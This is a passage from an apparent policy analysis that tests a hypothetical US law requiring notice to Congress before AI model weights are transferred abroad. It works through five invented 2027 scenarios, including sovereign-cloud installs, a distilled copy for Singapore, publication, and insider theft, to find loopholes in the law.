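Some foreign governments want more control than this. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes clouds that local companies run with American technology. One example is S3NS, which uses Google's software and is controlled by the French defence group Thales. The paper also describes "air-gapped" clouds, many of them secret, which have no connection to the provider's network and rely on security-cleared local staff.

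Governments have begun to buy closed models in this air-gapped form. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first closed frontier model that customers could run in their own buildings, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic offered nothing similar. Three Singapore government agencies were among the first users, according to Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore*. In November 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced that a NATO agency had bought its air-gapped cloud for classified work at a training and analysis centre. The product includes Gemini, and the centre is in Bydgoszcz, Poland, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud*. Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato* reported that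 Google had signed a similar deal with Britain's Ministry of Defence a few months earlier.

These buyers do not seem to get a copy they can use however they like. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies, according to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026). In the version for connected sites, the customer owns the servers, but Google manages the software and keeps the model inside encrypted virtual machines, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. OpenAI, which has partnerships with at least 18 countries, is stricter. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that it sells access rather than ownership, and OpenAI promises that nobody will get access to its models without its direct approval. There appears to be no public case of a government receiving a closed frontier model that it was free to copy and retrain.

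### The sample law

The sample law below was written for this test. Nobody has proposed it, and it is not the best law Congress could write. It uses a computing threshold and a disapproval vote because these are closest to the 2025 weights control and the AECA, respectively. Changing each one afterwards will show how much it matters.

| Choice | Value in the sample law |
|---|---|
| Covered event | A company puts a usable copy of a model's weights, encrypted or not, under the control of a person or facility abroad |
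| Company's own foreign sites | One filing per site, before the first covered model arrives |
| Trigger | Training took at least 10^26 operations |
| Countries | All, with a ban on transfers to countries under a US arms embargo |
| Review time | 20 days of informal review from the day the company files, then formal review of 15 days for close allies (the AECA's list) or 30 for others |
| Contents of notice | Model version, test results, site security, users, payments, and rights to copy or alter the weights |
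| Blocking power | Joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto, with a way to force a vote in both chambers |
| Emergency waiver | Two a year, with written reasons beforehand; each lapses if the recipient has not installed the model within seven days |
| Duties after approval | A list of all copies abroad every 1 January and 1 July, a new filing if a site changes hands, and a report of any suspected theft within two days |
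| Publication | No review, but the developer sends Congress its test results on the day of release |

The company files with Commerce and the committees on the same day, so legislators hear about a transfer at the start of informal review. Commerce sends the formal notice 20 days later.

All of this would have to be in a statute, because the BIS rule of November 2026 removed the export control on model weights to which Congress could have attached a notice requirement. BIS can also remove notice requirements in its own regulations. When it reversed a Biden-era firearms rule in September 2025, it also removed a requirement to notify Congress, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Reverses Biden-Era Firearms Export Control Rule* (2025) reported.

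The five transfers below are invented and set in 2027, as if the law were already in force. Their training figures use the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

### A classified data centre in Norway

*2 March 2027. 2 trillion weights, 40 trillion training tokens, 4.8 × 10^26 operations.*

Norway's defence ministry wants to use a model to search its networks for flaws. The developer plans to install an encrypted copy in the ministry's classified data centre. The model is well above the threshold, so the developer must file, and the committees learn of the plan the day it files. Commerce sends the formal notice on 22 March, and the developer can deliver the model on 6 April, 35 days after filing.

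Legislators would have a fair chance to improve the deal during informal review. For instance, they could ask whether Norway's military intelligence service will use the model, or place a hold until the developer agrees to encryption keys that expire.

Formally blocking the transfer would be nearly impossible. To leave time for a veto and an override before 6 April, both chambers would have to pass the resolution by about 24 March, two days after the formal notice. Many members would probably have left Washington by then for Easter, which falls on 28 March in 2027.

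The sample law covers encrypted copies, so a developer could not avoid review by arguing that a copy the ministry cannot read is not a transfer. The wording matters because buyers are already considering both fully isolated systems and commercial clouds protected by confidential computing. In June 2026, NATO invited bids for a cloud that would include one of each, for data classified up to NATO SECRET (NATO, 2026).

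The executive could better avoid review by transferring the weights itself. Suppose the National Security Agency already holds a copy for testing and gives it to its Norwegian counterpart. No one would have to file, because the sample law covers only companies. The AECA covers government sales as well as commercial ones, and a weights law should do the same, perhaps with notice to the intelligence committees for secret transfers.

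If the law were failing here, the most likely sign would be a press release. Google announced its NATO contract. If a company announced that an allied ministry was already using its model, without having filed at least 35 days earlier, legislators would know that someone had evaded the law or used a waiver.

### A cloud company's site in the Gulf

*4 May 2027. 1 trillion weights, 30 trillion training tokens, 1.8 × 10^26 operations.*

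An American cloud company wants to run a model at a data centre it owns and operates near Abu Dhabi, to serve customers in the region. The model is good at customer service and has no unusual hacking ability. The company has never kept a covered model at this site, so it must file. The committees learn of the plan on 4 May, the formal notice follows on 24 May, and the service can start on 23 June.

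The committees would learn useful things about the site, but they would have little reason to object to the model. If they did object, both chambers would need to pass a resolution by about 10 June to leave time to override a veto.

On 15 September, the company installs a successor that is far better at breaking into computers. The sample law requires only one filing for each site, so the company doesn't have to file again. Legislators first learn of the new model from the list they receive on 1 January 2028. The company controls the machines, so legislators could then press it to remove the model, but thieves would already have had 108 days to try to steal it.

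Cloud companies would still lobby for light treatment of their own sites, and they have a recent precedent. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. This exemption makes more sense for chips than for weights, because Commerce can still stop the next shipment of chips.

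A company could also interpret "site" too broadly. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule treats networked data centres as one when it measures how much computing they supply to Chinese companies, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by splitting the work. In a weights law, the same definition would let one filing cover buildings hundreds of kilometres apart, so the law should count each location separately.

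Outsiders could spot this failure fairly easily, because cloud companies tell customers which models they can use in each region. If a model is available in a region months before it appears on the list sent to Congress, Congress is missing the transfers that matter because of the one-filing rule.

### A copy for Singapore to fine-tune

*13 July 2027. 200 billion weights, 20 trillion training tokens, 2.4 × 10^25 operations.*

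A Singapore government agency receives its own unencrypted copy of a fairly small model, with the right to fine-tune it. The developer distilled the model from a much larger one, and it retains most of the larger model's hacking ability. This goes further than anything Computer Weekly described in Singapore, but a government that didn't trust a foreign company to keep a service running would want its own copy.

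The sample law requires no notice, because the model used less than a quarter of the threshold amount of computing. Legislators might never learn of the transfer, or they might learn of it from a newspaper or from Singapore. If they did learn of it, they could hold a hearing and make future transfers harder, but they could not get the copy back.

This outcome looks odd beside current chip controls. Commerce now requires a licence for advanced chips going to the agency because it considers the risk of diversion in Singapore high. The agency might therefore have to wait for permission to buy the server, while the model weights, which are easier to copy, arrived without review.

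The developer might have chosen this model without meaning to avoid review, because small models are cheaper to run. A developer that wanted to avoid review could stop training just short of 10^26 operations. A cluster of models for foreign governments slightly below that threshold would suggest this was happening, but Congress would see it only if developers had to disclose their training totals.

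### A model about to be published

*20 September 2027. 1.25 trillion weights, 40 trillion training tokens, 3 × 10^26 operations.*

A developer announces on 13 September that it will publish a model's weights on 20 September. Legislators learn of the plan from the announcement, but under the sample law they don't receive the test results until the day of publication, when anyone can already download the model.

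In the week between the announcement and publication, lawmakers could ask the developer to wait or press Commerce to act, though an order to stop publication might not survive a First Amendment challenge. If a developer announced nothing beforehand, lawmakers would have no time to do either.

Even a successful appeal to an American developer might achieve little. Lawfare reports that the day after Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. Members would need to know whether the American model could do something dangerous that these models could not.

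A developer could also avoid review of a private transfer by publishing the model. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* recommends open-weight models to governments whose data cannot leave the country and that cannot use an outside cloud service. These are largely the same customers that might otherwise ask for a private copy. A developer that faced 50 days of questions about a sale to one ministry could publish the model and let the ministry download it. Few companies would do this with their best product, but if a developer withdrew a filing and published the same model a few weeks later, that would be good evidence that the exemption had become a loophole.

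### A copy taken from a London office

*5 November 2027. 2 trillion weights, 2 terabytes.*

An engineer at an American developer's London office copies the model's weights onto a portable drive and takes it home without filing anything. The office had properly filed before it received its own copy.

The company notices on 1 December and must report the theft by 3 December, so legislators learn of it 28 days after it happened. They could ask what went wrong, and Commerce could stop the office from receiving further models. British police might arrest the engineer. None of this would help much if someone else already had a copy.

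Company approval does not solve the problem either. OpenAI's rule that nobody gets access without its consent would keep out strangers, but this engineer had consent. OpenAI also says it invests in preventing insider threats, and monitoring for them is more likely to catch the engineer than a filing in Washington is.

A company that feared lawsuits or a falling share price might keep calling the incident an unexplained data transfer. The sample law therefore starts the two-day deadline when the company suspects a theft rather than when it proves one. But it is hard to establish when that suspicion began, and a lawyer could dispute the date for weeks. The clearest sign that the law had failed would be the weights appearing on a public forum before the committees received a report. Several years without reports would be harder to interpret, because companies might be preventing thefts or failing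 to notice them.

### Results

| Transfer | Is notice due? | When legislators learn of it | What they could do | Easiest way to avoid review | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes | 2 March, 35 days before delivery | Ask questions and negotiate conditions; almost no time to block | A US agency supplies the copy | A ministry is using a model that nobody filed |
| Gulf site, May model | Yes | 4 May, 50 days before the service starts | Examine the site; block only with two thirds of both chambers | Call several locations one site | A model runs at a location with no filing |
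| Gulf site, September model | No | 1 January, 108 days after installation | Press for its removal | Rely on the May filing | Customers see the model before Congress does |
| Singapore | No | Perhaps never | Restrict future transfers | Use a small distilled model | Models cluster just below the threshold |
| Publication | Test results only | 13 September, from the news | Ask the developer to wait | Release without an announcement | A withdrawn filing, then publication |
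| London theft | Only after the theft | 3 December, 28 days after it | Investigate; stop further copies | Dispute whether it was a theft | Weights appear online before a report |

The sample law tends to give Congress early notice of the transfers that need it less. It covers the Norwegian copy, which has a careful recipient backed by a close ally, and the harmless model in the Gulf, but misses the dangerous model in the Gulf and the unencrypted copy in Singapore.

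### Requiring approval

If each covered transfer needed Congress's approval within 30 days of the formal notice, the Norwegian copy would probably still go ahead, because few members would want to refuse it. But it would probably happen after the Easter recess instead of on 6 April.

The Gulf site's May filing is the only case where the result might change. The president would need a majority in both chambers, which Democrats will control from January 2027. Several Democrats have objected to the Emirati partnership since 2025, so Congress could easily refuse the transfer of a customer-service model.

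The change would not affect the September model, the Singapore case, the published model or the theft, because Congress would have nothing to vote on. It might even make matters slightly worse, because the risk of a vote would give developers more reason to send small distilled models that did not require a filing.

### Allowing 60 days for formal review

If formal review lasted 60 days for every country, the Norwegian ministry would receive its model on 21 May and the Gulf service would start on 23 July. Members would have time to return from recess, pass a resolution and attempt an override.

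Opponents of a transfer would still need two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A longer review period changes the outcome only when Congress has the votes but lacks the time, and little in the record of arms sales suggests that this happens often. The extra time would be more useful for questioning officials, especially if they were slow to answer.

The whole process, including the 20 days of informal review, would take 80 days. That is nearly as long as the 86-day average gap between the versions of Claude Opus released from May 2025 to February 2026, so Norway would often receive a model just as its successor came out. The transfers that needed no filing would go ahead as before.

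### Testing for dangerous abilities

Replacing the computing threshold with a capability test makes the biggest difference. The revised law would require a filing for any model with a dangerous ability that the best published model lacks, and it would require developers to test distilled models as well as large ones.

Nothing would change for Norway. In the Gulf, the May model would need no filing, which would spare the committees some work. The September model would become the first covered model at the site. If the company filed on 15 September, legislators would learn of the model 108 days sooner than under the original law, and the company could not install it before 4 November. But the one-filing rule would allow the next, still more capable model to be transferred without a new filing, so the law would also need to require one whenever a model's dangerous abilities rose substantially.

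The Singapore copy would finally come before Congress. The committees would learn of it on 13 July and could question the right to fine-tune before the agency received anything. They might persuade the developer to supply an encrypted copy instead, or to keep the model on its own machines.

This result depends on good testing. If an outside tester found a listed ability in a model that its developer had declared harmless, that would show the testing had failed. No review before transfer would cover weights that are published or stolen.

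The Singapore case also shows why the capability test and the approval requirement work better together. Formal review would run from 2 August to 1 September, when Congress is normally on its summer recess. If the transfer could proceed unless Congress disapproved it, the developer could deliver the copy on 1 September without either chamber having met. An approval requirement would keep the copy in the United States until members returned and voted for the transfer.
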